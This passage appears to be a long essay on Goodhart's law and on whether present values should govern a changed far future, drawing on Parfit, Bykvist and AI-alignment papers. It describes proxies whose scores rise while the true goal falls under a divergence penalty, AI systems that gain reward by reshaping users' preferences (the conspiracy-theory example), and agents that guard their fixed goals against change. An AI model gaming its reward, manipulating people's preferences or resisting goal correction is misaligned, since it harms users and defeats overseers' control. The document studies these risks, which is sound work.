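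Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best state has at least one ignored feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximising the proxy never leads to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and today's world is better than every possible world in which that feature is at its minimum. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked, not on how far apart their utilities are.

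Given the theorem about ignored features, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. It is still useful because it replaces a general worry about proxies with a question people can investigate, namely whether the function ignores something we now have whose complete loss nothing else could make up for.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post about the statistics of proxies, objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out efficiency gains, because more of one thing always means less of another. This is partly right, since the model allows every feature to improve while there are spare resources, as there are at (3, 3), but doesn't allow discoveries that raise the resource limit.

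Over a long period, such discoveries could change the result. If the limit in Neth's example rises from 20 to 1,000, maximising x yields a value of 9.96 with no y. That is better than (3, 3), so Actual Balance no longer holds. But the best possible state is then worth 17.93, so the shortfall from it grows from 2.4 to about 8. If value were x × y instead, a world without y would be worth nothing however high the limit rose, and (3, 3) would always be better. Growth can therefore make up for a bad proxy, at least compared with today, if enough of one good can completely replace another.

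### When the errors have heavy tails

A second group of results models the proxy M as the target G plus a random error ξ, so that M = G + ξ. Suppose a planner considers only options whose M is above some threshold. The results describe how the average G of those options changes as she raises the threshold.

The answer depends largely on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws have heavy tails and normal distributions have light ones.

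Suppose G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the planner finds an option with M above 10. If the error ξ follows the same distribution, G and ξ are about ten billion times as likely to both exceed 5 as ξ is to exceed 10, so the option is probably very good. Suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. The probability that it exceeds 10 is then 1 in 1,000, more than 400,000 times the probability that G and ξ both exceed 5, so the option is almost certainly an ordinary one with an enormous error.

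*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption.

| Target | Error | What happens to the target as selection becomes stricter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal; may be correlated with the target but varies less | Keeps rising, although its correlation with the proxy falls to zero | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
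| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to its average without selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, with large errors mostly where the target is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Unlimited on the downside | Power law, with a heavier tail where the target is lower | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

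A high correlation between proxy and target is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to maximise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide for when the proxy's errors have thick tails. If the correlation is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the threshold is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general results for independent errors. If the error has a heavy tail and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target returns to its value without selection as selection becomes extreme. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target instead rises without limit.

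They also studied a common safeguard in training language models, a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. With heavy-tailed scores, the average score can rise without limit while the measured departure stays close to zero. For example, giving a one-in-a-thousand chance to an output that scores a million adds 1,000 to the average and leaves 99.9% of the behaviour unchanged. The scores from two scoring models of the time appeared to have light tails, so this was not yet a practical problem for those models.

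If the error is independent of the target, even extreme selection is on average no worse than choosing at random, though a planner may have done better to stop earlier. Selection can push the target below its unselected average only if the error depends on the target, as in the last two rows of the table. For example, if a function makes its largest errors about the worst worlds, the highest scores will come mostly from those worlds.

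A heavier tail is not always worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example where the target falls to its minimum, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because of how they link error and target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, acknowledge that the results on tails hold only for particular families of distributions. They still argue informally that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a complex goal leaves many ways for the error to grow. A stronger point is that nobody can work out in advance where a proxy will start to fail, since that would require a formula for the target, and anyone who had one wouldn't need the proxy.

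### What a long horizon adds

These theorems assume a fixed list of features, a fixed limit or a fixed distribution of errors. They also assume a true target, which people may dispute for the far future. None of the theorems is specifically about long periods, so applying them to the next thousand years is an analogy.

Goodhart problems bear on the far future most closely because more time allows more optimisation. The theorem about ignored features describes where maximisation ends but, as Neth points out, not how quickly the harm arrives. A proxy could work well for centuries before it fails. Patience may also make the problem worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran simulations in small artificial environments with random pairs of true and proxy objectives. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the true objective rose and then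 fell as optimisation increased, and the effect was less severe for short-sighted agents. These results are only suggestive for a planner with δ = 0, because a civilisation is much more complex than the simulated environments.

The analogy also depends on how much control the maximiser has. An economist who estimates the social cost of carbon influences some policies at the margin, whereas the planner in Neth's example controls everything. Neth grants that a lack of control could keep ignored features from falling to their minimum, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

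Nobody has proved that errors about the far future have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that feedback between an algorithm and its environment could produce them. Compounding is another possible source. Suppose a planner's estimates of long-run growth have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Over 500 years, an error of one standard deviation changes her estimate of consumption by a factor of about 12, and an error of three standard deviations changes it by a factor of about 1,800. Her errors about consumption therefore have a heavy tail. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, her errors about utility are normal again, but if utility is less curved, with η below 1, they remain heavy-tailed. Curvature therefore affects both how much future wealth is worth and how risky it is to choose the long-run plan with the highest score.

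A function for the far future must also rank worlds that its designers did not foresee. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about this. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy without knowing which outcomes will turn out to be attainable. A highly capable agent then learns what is attainable and maximises the proxy. To keep the expected true value above a safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the designer's real preferences:

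information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how far the threshold is above what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least four billion bits, which would fit on a memory stick. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far higher. In their example of an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes. A safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the agent can't achieve the first ones.

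The proof assumes that the values of outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as independent. Human values seem more orderly. Someone who values health in one world will probably value it in many others, and a short rule can express this. The theorem shows how badly a fixed function can do when values have no such pattern. Its relevance to the year 3000 depends on how much of the pattern still holds in unfamiliar worlds. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed action if optimisation is weak enough.

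Some of the unforeseen worlds will contain things that do not exist now, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's fixed list of features can't represent directly. If we extend the list by analogy, ignoring a new harm is more dangerous than ignoring a new good. A good that nobody has invented is already at its minimum, so a maximiser that ignores it can't make the world worse than today by eliminating it. The loss is a missed opportunity, as in Minimal Balance. But people today are completely free of a form of suffering that doesn't exist yet, and if the utility function leaves out that freedom, a maximiser may sacrifice it for a small gain elsewhere, as in Actual Balance.

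The function's terms may also stop making sense. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the phrase "ontological crises" for cases where an agent discovers that its model of the world, or even its goal, relies on categories that don't match reality. For example, the standard long-run formula multiplies utility by the number of people. If technology let minds merge and divide, there might be no fact about how many people there were, and the formula would give no answer until someone decided how to count them.

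Correction may still come too late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can keep gaining from incomplete proxies if they regularly replace them with proxies based on the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The proof requires that the maximiser wastes nothing and that the world changes slowly enough between reviews for the proxy to remain accurate near the current state. It also assumes that people know which features matter most, but harm may be hard to measure or slow to appear. The remedies that Neth considers face similar difficulties for the same reason.

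In Neth's example, a planner who starts at (3, 3) and raises x by 0.1 a year uses up her spare resources in about six years. If she reviews the proxy every year, she can switch to y soon afterwards, before she has lost much. If her first review comes after a century, she may find that y has been at zero for decades. A fixed function that is binding from 2030 to 3000 would allow no review for 970 years.

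## Should present preferences govern a future whose people will want other things?

A planner who reviews a utility function has to decide whose preferences it should match. If people in the year 3000 want things that people in 2030 would have hated, she could update the function to fit the new preferences or use it to resist them. Philosophers have mostly studied this conflict within a single life, where one person wants different things at different ages.

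### The young Russian

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

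The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the conflict. It also adds a third possibility, in which a friend with luxuries to sell teaches him to love wealth.

| What happens | Score by the young man's values | Score by the values he has in middle age |
|---|---|---|
| He signs, and becomes a conservative without land | 10 | −5 |
| He doesn't sign, and becomes a conservative landowner | −10 | 5 |
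| He doesn't sign, and his friend turns him into a lover of luxury | −12 | 20 |

Rigid extrapolation uses the young man's values throughout, so he should sign. If the choice depends instead on his values in middle age, he should spend more time with his friend.

### Acting on the values one has

Anyone who plans for the future has to use some set of values, and she can't use values she doesn't yet have. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) develops this argument with an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values risk and spontaneity, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he must weigh his future and present desires equally, he shouldn't sign petitions that might embarrass his respectable middle-aged self, unless an impartial calculation favours signing. Parfit thinks equal weighting is indefensible for desires that rest on value judgements, because the young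 man would be giving what he thinks worthless the same weight as what he thinks justified.

One objection to signing is that the young Russian might expect to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if the Russian can predict a particular change of mind, and believes the later view will be better justified, he has in effect changed his mind already. But the Russian believes his later view will be less justified, so on this argument he should sign.

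Parfit's reply works only for changes that a person can predict. Someone in 1700 could have expected later generations to understand ethics better without knowing what they would conclude, so she couldn't have adopted their views in advance, though she could have avoided limiting their choices. Most changes in values over a thousand years are probably unpredictable in this way.

Parfit also considers the sceptical question of why anyone should assume that her present values are the best justified. If this challenge succeeds, it supports giving equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, not only to those of one's own later selves. A planner who accepts it would have to consult her ancestors' values as well as her descendants'. Parfit is drawn to the challenge but also to the opposing view, since it may be absurd to tell someone not to value more what she values more.

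Desires that don't rest on value judgements are different. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to become one even if he later stopped wanting to. He then lost the desire, though he didn't think poetry mattered any less. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

The argument from present values supports extending ideals, such as the belief that nobody should own slaves, into the future, but it gives little support to extending tastes. Economists fit the standard long-run utility function largely to insurance purchases and answers about gambles, which reflect preferences closer to tastes than to ideals. An economist who chooses δ and η on ethical grounds, as Stern did, can use the argument more easily.

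### Binding a later self

Parfit himself used the Russian's case to examine the wife's promise. He suggests that what matters in a person's survival is a set of connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can vary in strength. When they become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife might then think that the young man she married has ceased to exist, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from a promise made to someone else. Parfit says that his view of identity makes this thought more plausible, but does not entail it.

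Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same view undermines the document. If one self can't bind another, the young man has no right to give away land that his later self will inherit. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Because her husband keeps many of his memories and traits, he may also keep some right to release her from the promise.

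Beck's first point applies only partly to generations. Living people already own today's forests and factories, so they have a better claim to dispose of them than the Russian has to his future estates. But a utility function binding until the year 3000 would also govern what people produce in 2500, which nobody alive today owns.

### Would a capable agent keep its goals?

Another argument for rigidity is that an agent judges any change to its goals by its present goals, as did the agent that replaced "now" with 2030 in its utility function. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The young Russian would avoid his friend for the same reason.

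In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist questions how widely the pill argument applies. The argument explains why an agent that already has a fixed goal would protect it, but not why an agent would come to have one. Many writers assume that an artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would have one final goal that directs all its abilities and that nothing inside the system can change. Humans aren't built this way. Our goals change, we often welcome the changes, and we still became far more capable than other apes.

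One reply is that unstable goals are wasteful. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and human Alice and werewolf Alice keep undoing each other's work. Each would like to restrain the other, and both might prefer to merge into a single agent with a compromise goal. This would push capable agents towards stable goals, whatever goals they started with. But Alice's two selves have a reason to compromise because they take turns, so each can retaliate against the other. The young Russian acts first, and his later self cannot retaliate. Future generations cannot retaliate against present people either, so present people are not under the same pressure to compromise with them.

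Nostalgebraist doubts that stable optimisers are more effective, because of Goodhart's law. People who train machine-learning models guard against it by inspecting each result, changing the target or the data, and training again. An agent that understood the danger might refuse to turn itself into a maximiser of a fixed function. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the agent might still agree once it was confident that it had found the right function.

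A different answer to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* suggests that existing values can approve of new ones. Someone whose only values are rules against stealing and killing can't use them to choose a charity. She might adopt utilitarianism for that choice, then restrict it wherever it conflicts with her old rules. Judging changes by present goals makes values rigid only on questions those goals already settle, and they may not settle questions about worlds that nobody has imagined.

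The question was still open in 2025, when Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* set out many goals that AI systems might have and tried to quantify his uncertainty about them. But even if every capable agent ends up with fixed goals, those goals may be bad. If Gandhi had swallowed a pill that made him want to kill people, he would refuse the antidote.

### Counting the preferences people will have

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and which time they are about. The young Russian's wish to spend this evening with his wife is a now-for-now preference. His wish about what happens to the land in twenty years is now-for-then, and his wish in middle age to keep the land will be then-for-then. Hare held that prudence should serve now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, but not now-for-then ones.

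Under Hare's rule, signing would be imprudent for the Russian. But prudence concerns only his own good, and he wants to sign for the sake of the peasants. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) uses Hare's categories to ask what a utilitarian who values satisfied preferences should do about past preferences, and sees no obvious way to resolve the difficulties.

Richard Brandt once held that a good life is one in which a person gets what she wants. Heathwood (2006) recounts in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that Brandt gave up the theory because he thought it could not satisfactorily handle changing desires. Suppose a man has wanted rock music at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week before the party he comes to prefer easy listening. If we add up all his desires, he should get rock, which seems wrong. But counting only what someone wants at the moment gets other cases wrong. A man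 who will want to play pushpin, a children's game, for only one more day and will then want poetry for the rest of his life should not get pushpin forever.

Adding up desires has a strange result for the Russian too, because whether he should help the peasants would depend on his life expectancy. Suppose he is a socialist for 20 years and a conservative for 10, and the table's scores measure how strongly he cares in each year. Giving the land away scores 20 × 10 − 10 × 5 = 150. If he is a conservative for 45 years instead, it scores 20 × 10 − 45 × 5 = −25.

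Heathwood replies that a desire theory can count a desire only if the person has it when it is satisfied. This favours easy listening for the birthday guest and poetry for the pushpin player. Heathwood prefers another version, in which people benefit from believing that they are getting what they want. The young Russian then benefits from expecting the peasants to have the land, and later, as a landowner, from thinking that he has kept it. By this measure, he would do best to sign a document he wrongly believes is binding. A planner who maximised such a function would have a reason to deceive people.

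Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, defends a similar principle, which he calls diagonalism, that a period of your life is good for you to the extent that you favour it while you are living it. He argues that a period you feel indifferent to at the time can't be good for you, however much you looked forward to it. In the Russian's case, this means using the last column of the table.

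Bykvist's view also helps with a problem that L. A. Paul raised in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul argued that people can't know what some experiences are like until they have them, and that these experiences may also change what they value. Becoming a parent is the standard example. A childless person's preferences are therefore a poor guide to how good parenthood would be for her. Diagonalism doesn't rely on those preferences, since it uses only the attitude to parenthood she would have as a parent.

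Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) further challenges rigidity. Suppose that if a woman led life A, she would rate A at 0 and B at −2, and if she led life B, she would rate A at 8 and B at 6. She would prefer A whichever life she led, but she would feel nothing about A while living it and would like B while living it. Bykvist concludes that B is better for her, so even a preference that never changes can fail to show which life is better. Full information might not resolve such conflicts either, because what an informed person wants still depends on her character.

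Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, thinks diagonalism seems convincing because people confuse two kinds of attitude. Suppose you like grapes but know that you will dislike them when you are old. You probably don't care now whether you get grapes in old age. You only think you would enjoy some if you had them now. But if you do care now about what will happen to your older self, Moreno sees no reason to exclude what happens then from how well you are doing today.

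Moreno's distinction is also useful over periods much longer than a lifetime. Someone who buys beef instead of beans in 2030 usually has no wish about what people will eat in 3000, so people living then can ignore her taste without frustrating any such wish. But if they bring back slavery, they frustrate the wish of someone who hoped there would be none in 3000. A utility function estimated from purchases and extended to 3000 treats the shopper's taste as if it were a wish about what people should eat then.

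Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) introduces the problem of choosing an act that one knows will probably change one's values. Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book of the same name proposes that a person should maximise a weighted average of the utility functions of her past, present and future selves. Under this rule, if the Russian only has to decide whether to sign, he should sign as long as his later self gets less than two-thirds of the weight. The calculation requires measuring the two selves' utilities on a common scale, and many philosophers doubt that such a scale exists.

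The friend with luxuries to sell changes the result. The friend's lessons beat both other options once the later self gets more than about 47% of the weight, because the young man would be choosing which later self to have, and an easily delighted one adds more to the average.

### Who shapes the preferences?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most methods for making AI systems do what people want assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores each step of what happens. In their model, a person can move between several states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the AI's actions can affect these moves. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores this at −100 at first, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist,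 he scores it at 100 each time.

They compare eight rules for deciding which reward functions count. The table applies four of them to the Russian.

| Rule | What counts | Best course for the Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The young man's values, at every date | Sign |
| Real-time reward | At each date, the values he has then | Learn to love luxury |
| Final reward | The values he ends up with, at every date | Learn to love luxury |
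| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of values he could come to have must rate a course at least as highly as doing nothing | Do nothing |

The real-time rule makes diagonalism an objective for an agent to maximise. Bykvist offers diagonalism as an account of how well someone's life is going, and it may be right as such an account. But an agent that maximises it has an incentive to give people preferences that are easy to satisfy. In Bob's case, this incentive appears as soon as the system plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a class of simple cases where influence is permanent, a system with a long enough planning horizon will always choose to influence the person if the average long-run reward is higher after the influence than it could ever be without it.

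A planner with δ = 0 gives utility in the distant future the same weight as utility today. Suppose changing what a population wants reduces utility by 1,000 units at first, then makes people happier by 0.01 units every year. After 100,000 years, the gains start to outweigh the loss, even if everyone alive today would hate the result. This is probably the best argument for keeping some present values fixed, because it doesn't depend on those values being correct. It depends only on the principle that whoever can alter later preferences shouldn't benefit from doing so.

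Holding the initial values fixed doesn't eliminate the problem, though. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep him believing in them, and will draw him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues also adapt Parfit's story about poetry. Derek wants to be a poet, so the system encourages him until he becomes one. This changes his preferences and he comes to hate the life, but the system keeps him in it because it is still maximising what he wanted at the start.

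The rule of unambiguous desirability avoids all these outcomes but often permits only inaction. The Russian can't sign because the conservative would object, and he can't visit his friend because the socialist would object. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful, even though their model assumes that everyone's reward functions, and the ways they change, are known.

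We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate. If Bob were a child who hated practising the piano and later loved it, the same figures could describe a good education. The same ambiguity arises in studies of real people. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants who repeatedly judged moral dilemmas relied on fewer features of the cases in later sessions. Their early answers are the better guide if they had stopped thinking about all the information, but their later answers are better if they had worked out what mattered to them.

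*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction with a system. If so, a test that checks only whether people got what they said they wanted can't distinguish a system that respects them from one that gained their agreement by changing what they want.

### How well people foresee their own change

The Russian is unusual in predicting that his ideals will fade. In "The End of History Illusion", Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared predictions with the recollections of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' recollections both covered the years from 30 to 40. At every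 age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered.

In a smaller experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, 61% more than the $80 they would pay to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago.

The main comparison is between different people, and those looking back may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this against a survey that tested the same Americans' personalities twice, about a decade apart. The actual changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted, but the check did not cover values.

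Part of the gap may come from reasonable forecasts. Someone who expects to change but has no idea in which direction may do best to predict that she will stay the same, even though this understates how much she will change. The results are therefore better evidence that people plan as if they won't change than that they believe they won't.

Some changes do have a typical direction. Older people tend to care more about tradition and security and less about novelty, as Nagel's young man expected. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked 934 people across four studies to report their past, present and expected future values, partly to see whether perceived changes follow the tensions between opposing values. But nobody has observed enough societies for long enough to find a typical direction of change over thousands of years. If people plan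 badly for their own tastes ten years ahead, a planner's confidence that her tastes will suit people in the year 3000 is very weak evidence that they will.

### From one life to many generations

Parfit compares successive selves with successive generations, and notes that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children. Generations are also less closely connected than the Russian landowner's younger and older selves, since the older man can remember why he once wanted to give the land away.

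The economist Robert Solow argued in "Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective" (1991) that we owe later generations the capacity to be as well off as we are, not any particular thing, because we don't know what they will like or what technology they will have. A generation may therefore use up a resource if it leaves something that serves equally well, such as machines or knowledge. This approach avoids having to predict tastes, but it doesn't work for things that have no substitute, such as an ancient forest, which money can't rebuild.

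Suppose a planner in 2030 can clear a forest that can't be restored and use the land for farming. By 2130 the farmland will be worth 10 units to people whatever their tastes, and clearing it now instead of in 2130 yields an extra 0.5 units. If people in 2130 will certainly value the forest at 8, she should clear it now. But suppose they are equally likely to value it at 4 or at 12, so that the average is still 8. If she leaves the forest standing, they can clear it in the first case and keep it in the second. They then get 10 or 12, an average of 11, which beats the 10.5 from clearing it now. Uncertainty about tastes favours conservation here because leaving the forest standing lets people decide once they know what they value.

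In early growth models, uncertainty about future tastes justifies more conservation if society expects later people to care more about the environment on average. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in "Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences", showed that this result depends on assuming that people value consumption and the environment independently. If each affects how much people value the other, the best policy also depends on how impatient society is, how quickly nature regenerates, the initial state of the environment, and when people expect tastes to change.

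A planner's choice can affect what people in 2130 want, though these calculations take their tastes as given. If the planner clears the forest, people will grow up without it. Suppose everyone values farmland at 10, but people who grow up with farmland value forests at 4 and people who grow up with the forest value it at 12. Each group will be glad of the choice that shaped its tastes, so the approval of later people is weak evidence that the planner chose well.

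The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adapted preference can be good for someone when viewed from one point in time and objectionable when viewed from another. The farmers' contentment may be an example. It is real, and taking away their fields to restore a forest they don't want might not benefit them. But someone in 2030 can still object to producing people who will not miss forests.

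Diagonalism would favour keeping the forest, by 12 to 10. However, this compares how strongly two different populations feel, which can't be inferred from their choices, just as it couldn't for the tea and coffee lovers. If the planner considers shaping tastes more widely, she could also score above 12 by raising people who are delighted with bare concrete.

Even without guessing which population will be happier, the planner has a reason to reject the concrete and keep the forest. Future people can still clear a forest they inherit, but they can't choose an ancient forest if they inherit farmland. Her wish to leave them that choice is itself a now-for-then preference, but acting on it restricts them less than acting on her tastes in landscape would.

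## Do reasonable extensions of the same values agree about the far future?

Goodhart's law applies only where a proxy can diverge from a target. The waiting-time rule in New Zealand's hospitals had an obvious target, which was to spare patients long waits. The target of a utility function that ranks worlds in the year 3000 is harder to identify, because nobody alive has ever had to choose between such worlds.

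Suppose a planner has to choose between two distant futures. In Bliss, beings feel constant, intense pleasure but have no friends, projects or knowledge. In Striving, people make discoveries and form deep friendships but feel much less pleasure. The planner fitted her utility function to choices people made in 2030, and it ranks Bliss higher. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on what the function is a proxy for.

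### Four possible targets

The target might be idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral judgements are about the reactions of an ideal observer, who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Other philosophers idealise each person separately. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, where their wishes would then agree. If idealised preferences are the target, the planner's function is wrong when people in 2030 would have chosen Striving after such reflection, even if none of them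 ever reflects.

Alternatively, some futures may be better than others regardless of what anyone prefers, as moral realists usually hold. The planner could then be wrong to choose Bliss even if everyone in 2030 and everyone in 3000 would approve of it after any amount of thought. Matching people's preferences perfectly would not guarantee success, and a function estimated from insurance purchases might be wrong about ordinary life too.

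Or present values may have many equally good extensions. Those values might rank both Bliss and Striving above extinction without settling which of the two is better. The planner would then choose wrongly only if every acceptable extension ranked her choice below another available option. She could permissibly choose Bliss, but she would be mistaken to tell later generations that their ancestors' values required it.

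Finally, there may be no fact of the matter about which distant futures are better. In that case, neither ranking would be incorrect, and the planner's function would have no target to drift away from. She could still contradict herself or be mistaken about what Bliss would be like. The lack of a target is also little comfort, because although a maximiser can miss a target that exists, without one the planner has no standard for correcting her function. People would still have to live in the world it selects, and they could hate it.

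### Steiner's case against true values

In "Reducing Goodhart", a series of posts about how AI systems could learn human values, Charlie Steiner argues that people have no true values for a proxy to track. His later comment *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* summarises the argument. Humans are collections of atoms that behave like agents only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Anyone who wants to extract values from them must first decide which atoms count as the person, and what to do if that person says different things at different times. These decisions affect which values are extracted, and there is no hidden list of true values to check the result against.

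Suppose Ben eats cake every evening and tells his friends every morning that he wants to stop. An economist who goes by his choices concludes that he values the cake more than his health, while a therapist who goes by what he says concludes that eating it is a lapse. A neuroscientist might find one circuit that drives the eating and another that drives the talking, but nothing in either circuit would show which one held his real values. In 2030, the choice between the two interpretations affects a few slices of cake. Over a thousand years, with technology that can reshape appetites, it could determine whether the world is full of irresistible temptations or has none.

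Someone might object that the usual framework can handle varying preferences. If a woman likes soup in winter and salad in summer, we can write her utility as u(food, season) and check the season before serving her. If she also has settled preferences about seasons, a planner who controls the weather can give her the season she likes best. She might prefer summer whenever it is winter and winter whenever it is summer, but this is no worse than other inconsistencies, which a theory of choice has to handle anyway.

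This addresses variation between seasons, but Steiner's argument also applies within a single season. Someone has to infer u(food, winter) from what the woman does in winter, and her winter behaviour may be as inconsistent as Ben's. Dividing her life into narrower circumstances doesn't help, because someone must still decide which of her acts express preferences and which are mistakes.

People may also have definite values that their behaviour alone can't reveal. Facts about evolution and the brain would rule out some interpretations, such as that Ben eats cake because he wants tooth decay. But Steiner needs only two reasonable interpretations that disagree about the far future, and these facts probably leave more than two. His argument therefore supports a family of extensions better than it supports the view that there are no facts at all, since on every reasonable interpretation people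 would rather not suffocate.

Steiner concludes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that researchers should work out how to learn values without needing true values. He challenges anyone with a favourite method for detecting values to say how it models humans and to compare it with reasonable alternatives. A long-run planner could take up this challenge by scoring each plan under several models of what people want and looking for plans that do well under all of them.

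### Why agreement ends where experience ends

Suppose each life has a score for pleasure, p, and a score for achievement, k. In every observed life, the two scores are about equal and lie between 1 and 10. Three economists each propose a different function for the value of a life: p, k, and the square root of p × k. All three functions give nearly the same number for every observed life, so they can't be distinguished by a survey. The table shows the values they give to typical lives in three futures.

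| Typical life | p | k | Value if only pleasure counts | Value if only achievement counts | Value if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very good life in 2030 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bliss | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Striving | 20 | 500 | 20 | 500 | 100 |
| A mixture | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Each function ranks a different future first, and two of the three rank Bliss below a very good life in 2030. But all three rank Striving and the mixture above 2030, so a planner who doesn't know which function is right can at least avoid Bliss.

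Theories of wellbeing may agree about familiar cases but disagree about the far future. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note in *No Easy Eutopia* that the popular theories are those that fit people's intuitions about practical cases, so it is unsurprising that they agree about those cases. The theories also agree today because money, education and health help people to get almost anything they might want. Once a civilisation has plenty of these, it must decide what to use them for, and the theories disagree about that.

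The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to San Francisco's railway lines, which share a route across the city and then end on opposite sides of the map. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the comparison in "An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024). Utilitarians and religious believers both favour giving to charity, but Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality recommends singing hymns in giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

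More reflection may not bring people back into agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot must still be close, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence about whether they would agree after much more.

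### Are other people's best futures worthless?

Carlsmith begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future lacking just one component of human values could be worth almost nothing. If its designers forgot about boredom, for example, people might replay one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument from extremal Goodhart. Once an extreme optimiser searches far beyond the range where two utility functions agree, the outcome that scores highest on one should score about as well on the other as a randomly chosen outcome, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless.

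Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's argument about machines applies equally to people. Suppose two utilitarians both want to fill the galaxies with pleasure but have slightly different ideas of what perfect pleasure is. If small differences in values make a future worthless, each should regard the other's ideal future as no better than a universe full of paperclips. The argument even applies to one person at different times. A book, a love affair or a minor illness might change her values slightly, so she couldn't trust the person she will be next week with the future.

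Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he wants readers to see where the reasoning leads so that they examine its premises.

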